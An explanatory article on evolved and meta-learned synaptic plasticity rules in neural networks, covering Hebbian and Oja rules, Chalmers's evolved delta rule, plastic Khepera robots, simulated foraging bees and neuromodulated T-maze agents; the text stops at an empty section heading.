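# Evolved and Meta-Learned Synaptic Plasticity Rules in Neural Networks

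## What a plasticity rule is and what the outer optimizer sets

An artificial neural network is a set of simple units, called neurons, that pass numbers to one another. A neuron's activity is the number it holds at a given moment. Each connection has a weight, which multiplies the number passing along it. A neuron adds up the weighted activities of the neurons that feed it and usually maps the total into a fixed range, often −1 to 1. The weights therefore largely determine what the network does. Normally, a training procedure sets the weights, and they stay fixed once the network is in use.

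The weights of a plastic network keep changing while it acts. A plasticity rule is the formula for these changes, and it uses only signals available at the connection: the activity at either end, the current weight, and sometimes a signal broadcast to the whole network. Soltoggio, Stanley and Risi (2017) point out in *Born to Learn*, a review of the field, that matching a rule to a network and a task by hand takes considerable effort. Since 1990, researchers have automated much of this work with a second, slower search that tries out rules and keeps those that lead the network to behave well. Machine-learning researchers call this arrangement meta-learning, or learning to learn.

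### Hebb's rule and why it runs away

Most of these formulas derive from an idea that the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949. Hebb supposed that when one nerve cell repeatedly helps make another fire, some growth or chemical change makes the first cell better at firing the second. The usual slogan, "neurons that fire together wire together," leaves out Hebb's requirement that the first cell help cause the second to fire, not merely fire at the same time.

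The simplest rule built on this idea is

Δw = η × x × y

where Δw is the change in the weight, x is the activity of the sending (presynaptic) neuron, y is the activity of the receiving (postsynaptic) neuron, and η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. Take a connection of weight 0.5 and hold the sending neuron at 0.8. Suppose that the receiving neuron has no other input and, to keep the arithmetic easy, does not squeeze its total. Its activity is then 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. With a learning rate of 0.1 the change is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.032, and the weight rises to 0.532. Had the two activities been of opposite sign, the same formula would have lowered it.

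When the step is repeated, the larger weight makes the receiving neuron more active, so the next change is 0.034, and the changes keep growing. Each step multiplies the weight by 1.064, so after a hundred steps it is near 250. Even if the receiving neuron's activity is limited so that it levels off close to 1, the weight still grows by almost 0.08 per step for as long as the input lasts. Zenke and Gerstner (2017), in *Hebbian plasticity requires compensatory processes on multiple timescales*, compare the effect to the shriek of a microphone placed too near its own loudspeaker.

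The crudest remedy is clipping, which puts a hard limit on the weight. Another remedy is decay, in which every connection loses a fixed fraction of its weight at each step. *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026) uses the rule Δw = η × x × y − λ × w, where λ is that fraction. With squeezed activity and a λ of 0.05, the weight in the example cannot rise above 1.6, because at that point the loss cancels the largest possible gain. But under a decaying rule, memories fade to nothing when input stops, as Miconi, Clune and Stanley note in *Differentiable plasticity* (2018).

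Oja's rule, a classic alternative, avoids that:

Δw = η × (x × y − y² × w)

The subtracted part grows with the square of the receiving neuron's activity, so it eventually matches the Hebbian part. In the example without squeezing, the weight settles at exactly 1. When the receiving neuron is silent, both parts are zero and the weight doesn't change. The correction has to act quickly. When Zenke and Gerstner made the correction depend on a slow running average of activity, the system became prone to oscillation or runaway growth.

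Runaway weight growth can hurt performance. In *Hebbian Attractor Networks for Robot Locomotion*, Dittrich, van Diggelen and Floreano (2026) evolved plasticity rules for simulated robots with and without a step that divides all the weights in a layer by the largest of them. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, the score rose from about 3,370 without the step to 6,385 with it. A comparable static network, whose weights do not change during use, scored about 3,500, so plasticity helped on this task only when the rule included the step.

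### The two loops

A rule like Hebb's has free numbers in it, at the least a learning rate, and a network may have a separate set for every connection. Something has to choose them. In all this research that is the job of an outer optimizer, either simulated evolution or gradient descent, and the search goes round like this:

1. The outer optimizer proposes a set of parameters, for example the coefficients of every connection's plasticity rule.
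2. A network with those parameters goes through one lifetime, an episode of acting in which the rule changes its weights step by step.
3. The experimenter scores the lifetime. The score is the outer objective: distance walked, say, or the number of correct answers.
4. The outer optimizer uses the score to adjust the parameters, and the experimenter discards the weights that the network acquired.

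The next lifetime starts with an adjusted version of the outer optimizer's proposal, but with none of the learning that took place under the earlier version. Similarly, animals inherit their parents' genes but not their parents' memories.

How the outer optimizer turns scores into better parameters depends on the method. Najarro and Risi (2020), in *Meta-Learning through Hebbian Plasticity in Random Networks*, used an evolution strategy, which tries many noisy copies of a parameter set and moves the set towards the copies that score well. For a four-legged walking robot they used a population of 500, with lifetimes of 1,000 timesteps. If h is the current list of parameters, the update is

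h_new = h + (α / nσ) × Σ F(h + σε_i) × ε_i

Here n is the number of copies, ε_i is the random noise added to copy i, σ is the size of the noise, F is the copy's score, and α is the step size. The update moves the parameters in the direction of noise associated with high scores. The method uses only the total score at the end of a lifetime, not how the network earned it.

Gradient descent requires the rule to be a smooth formula, because it traces the error back through the steps of the lifetime to work out how a small change in each parameter would have altered the error. *AutoHebb* (Levine, van Dijk and Kay, 2026) describes a recent system of this kind. The plastic weights start every episode at zero, a Hebbian rule changes them over a run of trials, and gradient descent on the errors then adjusts everything else. Levine and colleagues add that evolution could fill the same role as gradient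 descent.

A network need not receive any signal of the outer objective during its lifetime. Najarro and Risi's robot receives 28 numbers describing its position and movement but no reward, and only the evolution strategy uses the distance it walks. Levine and colleagues' networks, by contrast, receive a 1 after each correct answer and a 0 after each wrong one. An agent that receives no reward cannot tell whether its score has gone up or down, which limits what it can learn about the objective it was optimized for.

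### Four things an outer optimizer can specify

At minimum, the outer optimizer sets the weights, which then stay fixed. This produces a static network, the standard control in these experiments. A static network can still adapt its behaviour if it has recurrent connections, because earlier activity persists and can influence later behaviour. *Born to Learn* cites a 2003 food-foraging study in which plastic and non-plastic recurrent networks performed about equally well. Outperforming a static network without recurrent connections is therefore a fairly weak test of a plastic network.

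An outer optimizer can instead set a plasticity rule and leave the starting weights random. In 1990, in one of the first such experiments, David Chalmers evolved a single rule that applied to every connection. Najarro and Risi gave each connection its own version of the ABCD rule, which adds a term for each neuron's activity and a constant to Hebb's product of the two activities. The rule's four coefficients and the learning rate make five numbers per connection, or 61,440 for the walking robot's 12,288 connections. The robot begins every lifetime with random weights. Dittrich and colleagues' robots also start with random weights and use evolved ABCD rules.

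The third option is a rule together with weights, and here a common summary of the research goes wrong. It holds that the outer optimizer sets learning rules only, and that the weights all come from experience. For differentiable plasticity, the method of Miconi and colleagues that trains plasticity by gradient descent, this is false. The effective strength of a connection there is

w + α × Hebb

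where Hebb is a trace of recent joint activity that starts at zero in each lifetime, α sets how far that trace counts, and w is an ordinary fixed weight. Gradient descent trains both w and α, and both persist from one lifetime to the next. A connection with α at zero is wholly fixed; one with w at zero is wholly plastic.

The fixed part can be most of the network. In one of Miconi and colleagues' tests, the network sees a single example of each of five handwritten characters and must then classify a new one. They made only the last layer plastic, which added 320 plasticity coefficients to a network of 111,426 parameters in all. The layers that process the image are already trained, so during its lifetime the network only has to learn which labels go with their outputs. Levine and colleagues' networks also start life with trained fixed weights alongside blank plastic ones. In Najarro and Risi's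 car-racing task, evolution set 1,362 image-processing weights as well as the plasticity rules. Those weights stayed constant, while the other 91,328 started at random and changed.

This matters for any claim about what a network learned. When an agent with trained fixed weights handles something new, the cause may be its plasticity, the weights it started with, or how well the two work together. Only a control experiment can distinguish these explanations.

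Finally, the outer optimizer can specify a reward signal, or more broadly the signal that tells the network when to learn. The purest case that *Born to Learn* describes is the work of Nolfi and Parisi in 1993, who evolved networks with "auto-teaching" inputs. These supplied an error signal during the lifetime, so that evolution and not the experimenter settled what counted as an error. Mixed cases are easier to find. In AutoHebb a small control network takes in the main network's activity and the right-or-wrong feedback and puts out one number, m, which multiplies the Hebbian part of every weight change:

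P_new = λ × P + η × m × x × y

P is the plastic weight, and λ here is the fraction of it that remains from one trial to the next. A large m speeds learning, an m of zero suspends it, and a negative m reverses Hebb's rule. This is called neuromodulation, after the brain chemicals, such as dopamine, that appear to regulate plasticity in animals. The experimenters still decide which answers are correct, but the outer optimizer sets how feedback about a correct answer changes the weights. Many of the evolutionary experiments on changing rewards in *Born to Learn* divide these roles in the same way.

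Evolution can also set the wiring, and some researchers evolve the wiring while keeping the rule fixed. *Provably Sub-Linear Two-Timescale NeuroEvolution with Online Plasticity* (2026) describes a system that uses standard rules, such as Oja's. The environment's reward gates each change, and evolution searches for the pattern of connections. The paper presents this approach as the inverse of Najarro and Risi's hypothesis, and its results as suggesting that suitable wiring removes the need to search for rules.

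### Three kinds of novel condition

Researchers often justify plasticity by what it does in a novel condition, one that the outer optimizer never scored. "Novel" covers three different situations.

One kind of change is to the body or the physics, while the objective, here distance along a line, stays the same. Najarro and Risi evolved plastic and static networks on two robot bodies, one intact and one with a damaged right front leg, and then tested them with the damage on the left. The best plastic network walked 452 units on average and the best static one 68. The plastic network's flexibility came with a loss on the intact body, where it walked 1,051 units and the static network 1,604. These figures come from the best performers of a single evolutionary run, and results on the unfamiliar body varied widely.

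Another is a new task of a familiar kind. Miconi and colleagues trained their character-recognition networks on 1,523 classes of character and tested them on 100 others, with 98.3% of answers correct. The test characters were new, but training had covered the same form of problem over millions of episodes. A task can also be new within a network's lifetime even though the outer optimizer has trained on others of the same kind. Levine and colleagues give their networks items with a hidden ranking, let them learn from neighbouring pairs only, and then test them on pairs further apart. The network has not seen those pairs in its lifetime, but the outer optimizer's training episodes contained distant pairs of other items.

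The last is a changed reward, and here too, much of what looks new is new to the agent but not to the outer optimizer. In Miconi and colleagues' maze task, the agent has to find a reward placed on a different, randomly chosen square in each episode. But the outer optimizer scored agents on rewards placed all over the maze, and the objective was always to find the reward. A strictly new reward would reward behavior that had never been rewarded before, such as standing still in a robot evolved to walk. Najarro and Risi's robot would keep walking, because none of its inputs would reflect the change. An agent that does receive reward as an input might adjust, or it might keep pursuing whatever was associated with reward during the outer search.

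That last possibility is why people who argue about the goals of AI systems care about such small networks. They worry about goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in a novel condition but pursues something other than the outer objective. They often reason from human evolution, and some of them hold that evolution specified how brains learn but left values to arise from the learning. In plastic networks, an experimenter can inspect both loops, change the reward, and watch what the agent does.

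## The first evolved learning rules, 1990 to 2000

Before 1990, researchers who combined simulated evolution with neural networks mostly evolved the weights or the wiring. If a network also learned during its lifetime, it used an algorithm the experimenters had chosen, usually backpropagation, the standard gradient descent method for training multilayer networks. Around 1990, two groups began to search for the learning rule itself.

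In *Learning a synaptic learning rule* (1991), Bengio, Bengio and Cloutier treated the rule as a formula, shared by many neurons, with adjustable parameters. This made finding a good rule an ordinary optimization problem, and they considered both gradient descent and genetic algorithms, which mutate and recombine strings of bits. They still had to fix the form of the formula in advance. In *Use of genetic programming for the search of a new learning rule* (1994), the group evolved the form as well, and their best rule beat backpropagation on the tasks they used.

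A learning rule that works on the tasks used to tune it may fail on others. In *On the Search for New Learning Rules for ANNs*, Bengio, Bengio and Cloutier (1995) studied this the way machine-learning researchers study ordinary training, by optimizing a rule on one set of tasks and testing it on another. Chalmers (1990) had already run a simple version of that test in *The Evolution of Learning*.

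### Chalmers's ten coefficients

David Chalmers, now better known as a philosopher of mind, started from networks that could not learn at all. He let a weight change depend on four quantities: the sending neuron's activity x, the receiving neuron's activity y, the current weight w, and a training signal t, which is the correct output. His networks therefore had a teacher. The rule adds up these four quantities and their six pairwise products, each with its own coefficient, and multiplies the total by a scale:

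Δw = k₀ × (k₁w + k₂x + k₃y + k₄t + k₅wx + k₆wy + k₇wt + k₈xy + k₉xt + k₁₀yt)

Every connection in the network uses the same coefficients. Hebb's rule is the special case in which only k₈ is nonzero. Oja's rule lies outside this space because it includes the product y²w.

Chalmers coded the rule in a genome of 35 bits. Five bits give the scale k₀, one for its sign and four for its size, which is either zero or a power of two from 1/256 to 64. Each of the other ten coefficients takes three bits, one for its sign and two for a size of 0, 1, 2 or 4. For example, the genome

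11011 000 000 000 000 000 000 000 010 110 000

sets k₀ to 4, k₈ to −2, k₉ to 2 and everything else to zero. The rule is then Δw = 4 × (2xt − 2xy), or 8x(t − y).

This is a version of the delta rule, a well-known learning rule that engineers had designed by hand:

Δw = η × x × (t − y)

The delta rule looks like Hebb's rule with the receiving neuron's activity replaced by its error. For example, if η is 4, the connection's weight is 0.5, the sending neuron's activity is 1 and there is no other input, the receiving neuron's total input is 0.5. The usual S-shaped function converts this to an activity of 0.622. If the correct output is 1, the error is 0.378, and the weight rises by 4 × 1 × 0.378 = 1.51, to 2.01. The same input now produces an output of 0.882, so the next change is only 0.47. The changes shrink as the error does, whereas under the simple Hebbian rule they kept growing.

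The networks had a single layer of connections from the inputs to one output neuron. Such a network can learn only linearly separable tasks, those in which comparing a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold gives the right answer. Chalmers prepared thirty such tasks, with two to seven inputs each. One required the network to detect whether its fifth input was on, and another required it to recognize a single pattern among twelve.

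To score a rule on a task, Chalmers gave a network random weights between −1 and 1 and ran it through the task's examples ten times while the rule changed the weights. He then measured the average error on those same examples and converted it to a percentage, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. The rule's overall score was the mean of its scores on all the tasks, typically 20. Each run evolved a population of 40 genomes for 1,000 generations, so it tried at most 40,000 of the 34 billion possible genomes.

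In the first generation, every rule scored between 40% and 60%. After 1,000 generations, the best rules from ten runs averaged 92.3%:

| Best rule of the run | Number of runs | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 8(x − 0.5)(t − y) | 1 | 98.3% |
| 4x(t − y), the delta rule | 1 | 98.0% |
| 4(x − 0.25)(t − y) | 1 | 97.6% |
| 0.25 × (4t − 2y − x − 2xy + 4xt − 2yt) | 3 | 92.9% to 94.3% |
| x(t − y), the delta rule with a lower rate | 1 | 89.6% |
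| Other rules | 3 | 79.2% to 89.8% |

The delta rule reappeared in two of these ten runs, and two more produced close variants. Chalmers estimates that evolution found the rule in perhaps 20% of runs with similar settings. The version with the lower learning rate did worse because ten passes through the examples were too few for it to learn fully.

The rule that evolved three times, more often than the delta rule in these runs, is usable, but a person would be unlikely to design it. When the input is on, it always moves the weight in the right direction, but it keeps changing the weight even when the output is already correct. For example, it adds 0.25 to the weight when the input, the output and the correct answer are all 1.

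Evolution's rediscovery of the delta rule is less impressive if the search space contained many good rules. Chalmers conceded that it was no coincidence that his ten terms could express the delta rule, since he already knew that a formula this simple would work. Evolution still had to find the rule using only fitness scores. But the result gives little reason to expect evolution to find a more complicated algorithm. Chalmers thought that evolving backpropagation this way would require either a very complex genetic code or one designed specifically to allow it.

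### How many tasks it takes to get a general rule

In each run, Chalmers held back ten of his 30 tasks. The ten best rules averaged 92.3% on the 20 tasks used in evolution and 91.9% on the ten held back, so they had hardly specialized.

He then varied the number of tasks used in evolution from 1 to 20, with ten runs for each number. The score on the tasks used in evolution stayed near 90% throughout, while the score on new tasks rose with the number of tasks. With a single task, the evolved rules averaged 89.7% on that task and 53% on ten others, barely above chance. With up to nine tasks, the score on new tasks was better than chance but well below the score on the tasks used in evolution. At about ten tasks, the two scores were nearly equal.

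A rule can specialize in one task even though every connection uses the same formula and the weights start at random. Chalmers doesn't list the rules that evolved for single tasks, but it's easy to construct one. Suppose the task is to recognize one pattern in twelve, so the correct output is 0 for the other eleven. The rule Δw = −x doesn't use the training signal. It lowers the weight of every active input until the network outputs 0 for every pattern. The network is then wrong on only one pattern and scores about 92%, as much as the average evolved rule, without having learned anything about that pattern. On another of Chalmers's tasks, where the correct output is 1 for seven patterns in twelve, the same rule would score about 42%. A high score on one task therefore doesn't show whether a rule learns or merely suits that task.

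Chalmers connected this to the dispute over how much of the mind is innate. He suggested that a rule evolved on a single task could be seen as the process by which an innate capacity develops. The network lacks the ability at the start of its lifetime, but its genome holds information specific to the task, and the ability develops through an expected course of experience. When evolution used many tasks, the networks inherited only a general way of learning, much like the blank slate described by empiricist philosophers. He cautioned that the comparison is limited because his genomes specified nothing about a network's initial state, whereas natural genomes appear to carry a great deal of information about an animal's initial structure.

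A second limit is that the held-back "new" tasks came from the same pool of linearly separable problems, and each required the network to match a training signal that it received throughout its lifetime. The delta rule will fit a network to any targets that a single layer can represent. Chalmers chose this kind of learning because it was the easiest and best understood, and he proposed learning from reward as a harder case to try next.

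### Robots that start from random weights

A robot exploring a room usually has no correct outputs to learn from. In *Evolutionary Robots with On-line Self-Organization and Behavioral Fitness* (2000), Floreano and Urzelai at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne evolved plasticity rules for robots that received neither a training signal nor a reward.

Like Chalmers, they gave networks random weights at the start of every lifetime, but they did so to prevent evolution from storing skills in the starting weights. Other researchers had evolved starting weights and then let an established learning algorithm adjust them. Since learning takes time, evolution tends to favour agents that start life with skills already in their weights, and the agents become less plastic over the generations. Najarro and Risi later used random starting weights in much larger networks.

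Each connection followed one of four rules, which Floreano and Urzelai based on findings about the nervous systems of mammals. With activities and weights all between 0 and 1, and after some multiplying out, the rules are:

- **Plain Hebb:** Δw = (1 − w)xy. The weight can only grow, and it grows more slowly as it nears 1.
- **Postsynaptic:** Δw = y(x − w). While the receiving neuron is active, the weight moves towards the sending neuron's activity.
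- **Presynaptic:** Δw = x(y − w). While the sending neuron is active, the weight moves towards the receiving neuron's activity.
- **Covariance:** the weight grows if the two activities differ by less than half their maximum and shrinks if they differ by more.

A learning rate of 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9 multiplies the weight change. All four rules keep the weight between 0 and 1. The genome also fixes whether a neuron's outgoing signals are positive or negative, and no rule can change this sign during a lifetime.

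In earlier experiments, every connection had its own entry in the genome. Here, all connections into a neuron shared one rule and one learning rate, so the genome needed only five bits per neuron, or 60 bits for a network of 12 neurons and 144 connections.

The robot was a Khepera, a miniature wheeled machine with infrared sensors and a simple camera. It had to turn on a lamp by driving over a black patch of floor at one end of a small arena, then cross to the other end and stay on a grey patch under the lamp. A black stripe on the wall marked the switch. Each lifetime lasted 500 steps of 0.1 seconds, and the score was the share of steps the robot spent on the grey patch with the lamp on. The robot got no credit for finding the switch or avoiding walls, and its network could not sense the colour of the floor.

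After 200 generations in simulation, the best plastic robots scored about 0.6 and the best robots with genetically fixed weights about 0.5, averaged over ten runs. A robot that the experimenters drove by hand scored about 0.75. The plastic robots took 40 generations to reach a level that took the fixed-weight robots more than 100. When Floreano and Urzelai replaced the plasticity rules with random weight changes, the best robots scored only 0.1 to 0.2, so weight change alone does not explain the plastic robots' advantage.

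The fixed-weight networks were a reasonable control because they had recurrent connections. In *Learning and evolution*, Nolfi and Floreano (1999) describe earlier networks of this kind, evolved by Yamauchi and Beer, that appeared to learn from reward even though their weights stayed fixed.

A difference in genome length weakens the comparison. Fixed weights need an entry for every connection, so the fixed robots had 720 bits to evolve, while the plastic robots had 60. Fixed robots with a short genome, which set one strength for all the connections into a neuron, scored zero. A shorter genome is usually easier to search, which may account for some of the plastic robots' advantage in speed. When the researchers added 20 neurons, the plastic robots needed 160 bits and did nearly as well as before, while the fixed ones needed 5,120 bits and did badly. The same problem affects an experiment in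 which Floreano and Urzelai let evolution choose between plastic and fixed connections for each neuron. Evolution increasingly chose plastic ones, but these also had the shorter code. In Floreano and Mondada's earlier study of simple navigation, both kinds of network had an entry for every connection. Plastic and fixed robots ended up performing equally well, though the plastic ones took fewer generations.

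### The robots in changed environments

In a 2001 follow-up, *Evolution of Adaptive Synapses*, Urzelai and Floreano first checked whether the best plastic robots needed their weights to keep changing. They froze one such robot's weights at small random values, at the maximum, or at the average value each weight had taken during a successful lifetime. They tested each condition ten times, and the robot scored zero in all thirty tests. The weights kept their inherited positive and negative signs, so the signs alone could not have produced the behaviour.

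The researchers also recorded the weights during a lifetime. Many kept changing instead of settling after an initial learning phase, with large shifts around the moments when the robot headed for the stripe, switched on the lamp and reached the grey patch. Weights copied from the first of those moments made the robot approach the stripe when the lamp was off, while those copied from just after the lamp came on made it ignore the stripe and drive towards the light. The plasticity switched the robot from one part of the task to the next.

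Urzelai and Floreano then stopped evolution and changed the conditions in four ways:

1. They painted the lower part of the white walls grey or black. Dark walls reflect less infrared light, so the robot detects them later. The plastic robots could still do the task, with somewhat lower scores. None of the fixed robots could, and a typical one got stuck against the wall.
2. They moved the networks from simulation to a real Khepera. The plastic robots lost less of their score than the fixed ones, which hit walls and stayed there or failed to approach the light.
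3. They put the networks into a Koala, a larger robot with six wheels and longer-range infrared sensors. The plastic networks lost little. In the trials that the paper illustrates, a plastic network averaged 0.32 and a fixed one 0.07.
4. They placed the switch, the lamp area and the robot at random positions in simulation. The plastic robots lost about 25% of their score and the fixed ones about 65%.

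In each case, the difference in loss between plastic and fixed robots was statistically significant, although each group held only ten evolved individuals. These tests are better evidence for plasticity than the scores during evolution, because a short genome explains why a search is quick but doesn't obviously explain why the resulting robots cope with a change such as black paint. Some doubt remains because the fixed robots drove in loops that suited the exact shape of the arena, and Urzelai and Floreano did not evolve any robots in several arenas at once, which might have led the fixed ones to develop better habits. They mention this method but object that the experimenter has to know in advance what is likely to change.

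The task stayed the same in all four changes. The robot still had to find the switch and then sit under the lamp, the only behavior it had been selected for. Urzelai and Floreano avoid the word "learning" because they had no evidence that a robot acquired new knowledge or could pick up a different task. Chalmers's results support this caution. He needed about ten tasks before evolution reliably produced general rules, and with a single task it could produce a rule that worked for little else. Random starting weights don't prevent this, because evolution can encode information about the task in the rules.

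A small change to the task showed how narrow the robots' rules were. When the experimenters turned off the lamp while a robot was sitting on the grey patch, the robot turned on the spot instead of going back to the switch, which would have raised its score. Robots had lost sight of the light during evolution only when they were facing the wrong way, so turning had been the right response. The robot's rules could not restore the weights that had drawn it to the black stripe, because robots had never been scored on a second trip during evolution.

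## Evolved rules that respond to reward, from 2001

Floreano and Urzelai's rules did not use reward. Starting in 2001, researchers evolved rules that did, so that an agent could follow a reward that moved during the agent's lifetime.

### The third factor

A three-factor rule multiplies the two activities in Hebb's rule by a further signal, M, which depends on reward, like the m in AutoHebb:

Δw = η × M × x × y

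The usual test is a T-maze, a corridor that ends in a junction with an arm on each side. Suppose one arm holds a reward of 1 and the other a reward of 0.2. The larger reward is on the right for the first two trips of the network's lifetime and on the left after that. A single connection decides the turn. At the junction, the sending neuron's activity is 1. The receiving neuron's activity is 1 if the weight is positive, which means a right turn, and −1 if the weight is negative, which means a left turn. M is the reward minus 0.6, the learning rate is 1, and clipping keeps the weight between −1 and 1.

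| Trip | Weight before | Turn | Reward | M | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | right | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.9 | right | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.0 | right | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.6 | right | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.2 | right | 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| 6 | −0.2 | left | 1.0 | 0.4 | −0.6 |

The agent makes three poor trips before it changes sides. With a learning rate of 5, one poor trip would be enough. Without M, every right turn would increase the weight regardless of the reward, and the agent would keep turning right permanently.

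The example fixes the baseline at 0.6 in advance. If the rewards fell to 0.5 and 0.1, M would be negative in both arms and the agent would abandon each in turn. The example also delivers the reward at the moment of the turn. In a real maze the reward comes several steps later, when the neural activity that produced the turn may have ended.

### Bees that learn which flower pays

In experiments by the biologist Leslie Real, bumblebees foraging on blue and yellow artificial flowers quickly changed their preference when the contents of the two colours were swapped. They also preferred consistent rewards. When every blue flower held 2 microlitres of sugar solution and one yellow flower in three held 6, the bees made about 85% of their visits to blue, even though the average reward was the same.

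Niv, Joel and colleagues (2001), in *Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Uncertain Environments*, evolved simulated bees for a similar field, and Niv and colleagues (2002) extended the work in a longer paper with the same main title. A bee's life consisted of 100 landings, and its score was the average nectar per landing. Every flower of one colour held 0.7 microlitres. A fifth of the flowers of the other colour held 1 microlitre and the rest held none, for an average of 0.2. The colours were assigned at random in each generation and swapped nectar contents once during the middle half of the bee's life, so an inherited preference for blue or yellow was no use.

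The genome had 28 genes. Fifteen of them described the bee at birth, including which connections existed, their starting weights and how readily the bee changed direction. The other thirteen described learning: two sets of ABCD coefficients, a learning rate, and four on-off genes that could make plasticity in one part of the network depend on activity in another. These last genes allowed evolution to build a gate, so that

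Δw = η × (A × x × y + B × x + C × y + D)

when the gate is open, and zero otherwise. In every successful run, the gate that evolved let the colour weights change only when the bee landed.

The rule solves the baseline problem neatly. The network had inputs for the change in how much of each colour the bee could see. On landing, the chosen colour drops out of view, so its input is −1. The output neuron adds that input, multiplied by the colour's weight W, to the nectar R, which gives an activity of R − W. If A is −1 and the other coefficients are zero, the change in the weight is

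ΔW = η × (−1) × (−1) × (R − W) = η × (R − W)

This rule has the same form as the delta rule that Chalmers's runs rediscovered, with nectar in place of the training signal. W comes to represent the nectar the bee can expect from that colour, and the bee learns from the difference between the nectar it expected and the nectar it got.

Only the A term evolved consistently across runs. Its average was between −1.0 and −1.7 in all five successful runs, while the other coefficients were smaller and varied in sign, though they still affected behaviour. The weight of the colour the bee did not choose changes by η × (C × (R − W) + D), so a positive D makes an unvisited colour gradually more attractive until the bee returns to check it. In one run, 82 of the last hundred bees had a positive D, and in another none did. Selection for the same outer objective therefore produced some bees that explored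 a lot and others that mostly stayed with the better flower.

### Risk aversion and matching

Niv and colleagues tested 200 evolved bees on two flower colours with the same average nectar. One colour always held 0.5 microlitres, and the other held 1 microlitre half the time. The bees consistently preferred the reliable colour. This preference could have been left over from evolution, when the reliable colour was also the richer one. So the researchers evolved new populations in a field where both colours were reliable, one with 0.8 microlitres and the other with 0.3. These bees also avoided the variable flowers when tested, although they had never encountered them before.

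The cause was fast learning. The evolved learning rates were around 0.8, so one empty flower cuts an expectation of 0.5 to 0.1. The bee then favours the reliable colour and gets no new information about the variable one. A lucky find raises the expectation just as sharply, but the bee soon returns to that colour and meets an empty flower. Low expectations therefore last longer than high ones, which psychologists call the hot-stove effect.

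Niv and colleagues also proved that the bias follows from this kind of learning whenever one option is constant, under fairly mild assumptions about how the bee chooses. If p is the probability of choosing the variable colour given the bee's current expectation, the share of visits that colour gets is

f = 1 / average(1/p)

where the average runs over the expectations that its past rewards produce. Take a bee that remembers only the last variable flower it visited. Suppose it chooses that colour 80% of the time after a full flower and 20% of the time after an empty one. Those probabilities average 50%. But the next visit comes after 1.25 landings on average in the first case and after 5 in the second. The mean is 3.125 landings per visit, so the colour gets only 32% of visits. Slower learning shrinks the bias, because expectations then swing less, but any learning rate above zero leaves some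 of it.

Economists usually explain risk aversion with a curved utility function, in which each extra unit of reward is worth less to the chooser than the one before. The simulated bees had no such function, because their networks received the raw amount of nectar.

The bees' second habit was probability matching, or choosing options in proportion to how often they give a reward. When every full flower held the same amount but one colour was full 80% of the time and the other 40%, the bees divided their visits in a ratio slightly below two to one. They did this because they learned so fast that their expectation for each colour jumped between nearly zero and nearly one, and the expectation for the better colour spent more time near one. An earlier explanation, that matching spreads competing foragers across a field until no individual gains by moving, doesn't apply here because these bees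 had evolved and fed alone.

Risk aversion cannot have been selected in the populations that evolved without risk, and it did not reduce the nectar collected in a test where both colours averaged the same. Matching worked against the outer objective because it did reduce the nectar collected. A bee that always visited the 80% colour would collect 0.8 microlitres per landing, while perfect two-to-one matching collects 0.67. The two colours changed places halfway through the test, so it was worth checking the other colour sometimes, but hardly on a third of all visits. Risk aversion would also reduce the nectar collected if the variable flower were somewhat richer. *The role of beginner's luck in learning to prefer risky patches*, a study of house sparrows, cites other work in which learning rules led to a preference for a surer but less profitable option.

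The preferences were therefore by-products, as Niv and colleagues concluded. Selection favoured rapid learning because a bee had to respond quickly when the flowers changed places, and rapid learning produced the two biases. The bees still sought nectar but misjudged where to find it. Someone who saw only their choices might well have inferred that they preferred certainty, although neither the genome nor the outer objective contained such a preference. It is unclear whether selection would have reduced the biases in a field where they were harmful. When Niv and colleagues tried to evolve bees with two variable colours, the scores stayed at chance even after thousands of generations.

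### Neuromodulation in the T-maze

Niv and colleagues had fixed the layout of the network and let evolution choose only which connections and gates to use. *Evolving Neuromodulatory Topologies for Reinforcement Learning-like Problems* (Soltoggio, Dürr and colleagues, 2007) removed that restriction. Its networks could contain ordinary neurons, which pass on activity, and modulatory neurons, which only scale the plasticity of the connections into their target neurons. Evolution chose how many of each to include and how to connect them. The task was again bee foraging, but each lifetime ran through three reward schemes, including one in which both colours were sometimes empty. A single evolved network handled all three schemes and clearly outperformed the earlier design.

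The T-maze experiments came a year later. Soltoggio, Bullinaria and colleagues (2008), in *Evolutionary Advantages of Neuromodulated Plasticity in Dynamic, Reward-based Scenarios*, used the rule

Δw = tanh(m/2) × η × (A × x × y + B × x + C × y + D)

where m is the total signal reaching the neuron from modulatory neurons. The tanh function squeezes the first factor into the range −1 to 1. The reward is an ordinary input here, so evolution had to find a way of turning it into a useful m.

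The agent made 100 trips in a single T-maze, or 200 in a double one with two junctions in a row and four ends. One end held a reward of 1.0 and the others 0.2, and the large reward moved about every 50 trips. The agent also had to find its way home after each trip. The penalty was 0.3 for failing to return home and 0.4 for crashing into a wall.

The best possible average was 98.8 in the single maze. Even a perfect agent loses 0.4 on average because it has to guess on its first trip, and 0.8 because it makes one wasted trip when the reward moves. In the double maze the best possible average was 195.2. An agent that navigated flawlessly but always went to the same end would average 60 in the single maze and 80 in the double.

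Soltoggio and colleagues ran evolution 50 times for each of three kinds of network: static, plastic with m fixed at 1, and plastic with working modulatory neurons. They then tested the best network from each run over 100 lifetimes. Both kinds of plastic network did far better than the static ones. Modulation added little in the single maze but improved performance considerably in the double maze, bringing it close to the maximum.

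Two further tests suggest that the modulatory neurons were useful. The researchers continued evolution for another thousand generations in which mutations could delete neurons but not add them. Modulatory neurons disappeared where they had no effect on plasticity, but about two per network remained where they did. The researchers also switched off modulation in finished networks. The agents kept the basic navigation that had evolved, following corridors and turning at junctions, but most could now turn in only one direction, and none could learn where the large reward was.

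The disabled networks also did worse than networks that had evolved without modulation. Evidently, the rest of the network had evolved to depend on modulation.

### Simpler networks that also follow a moving reward

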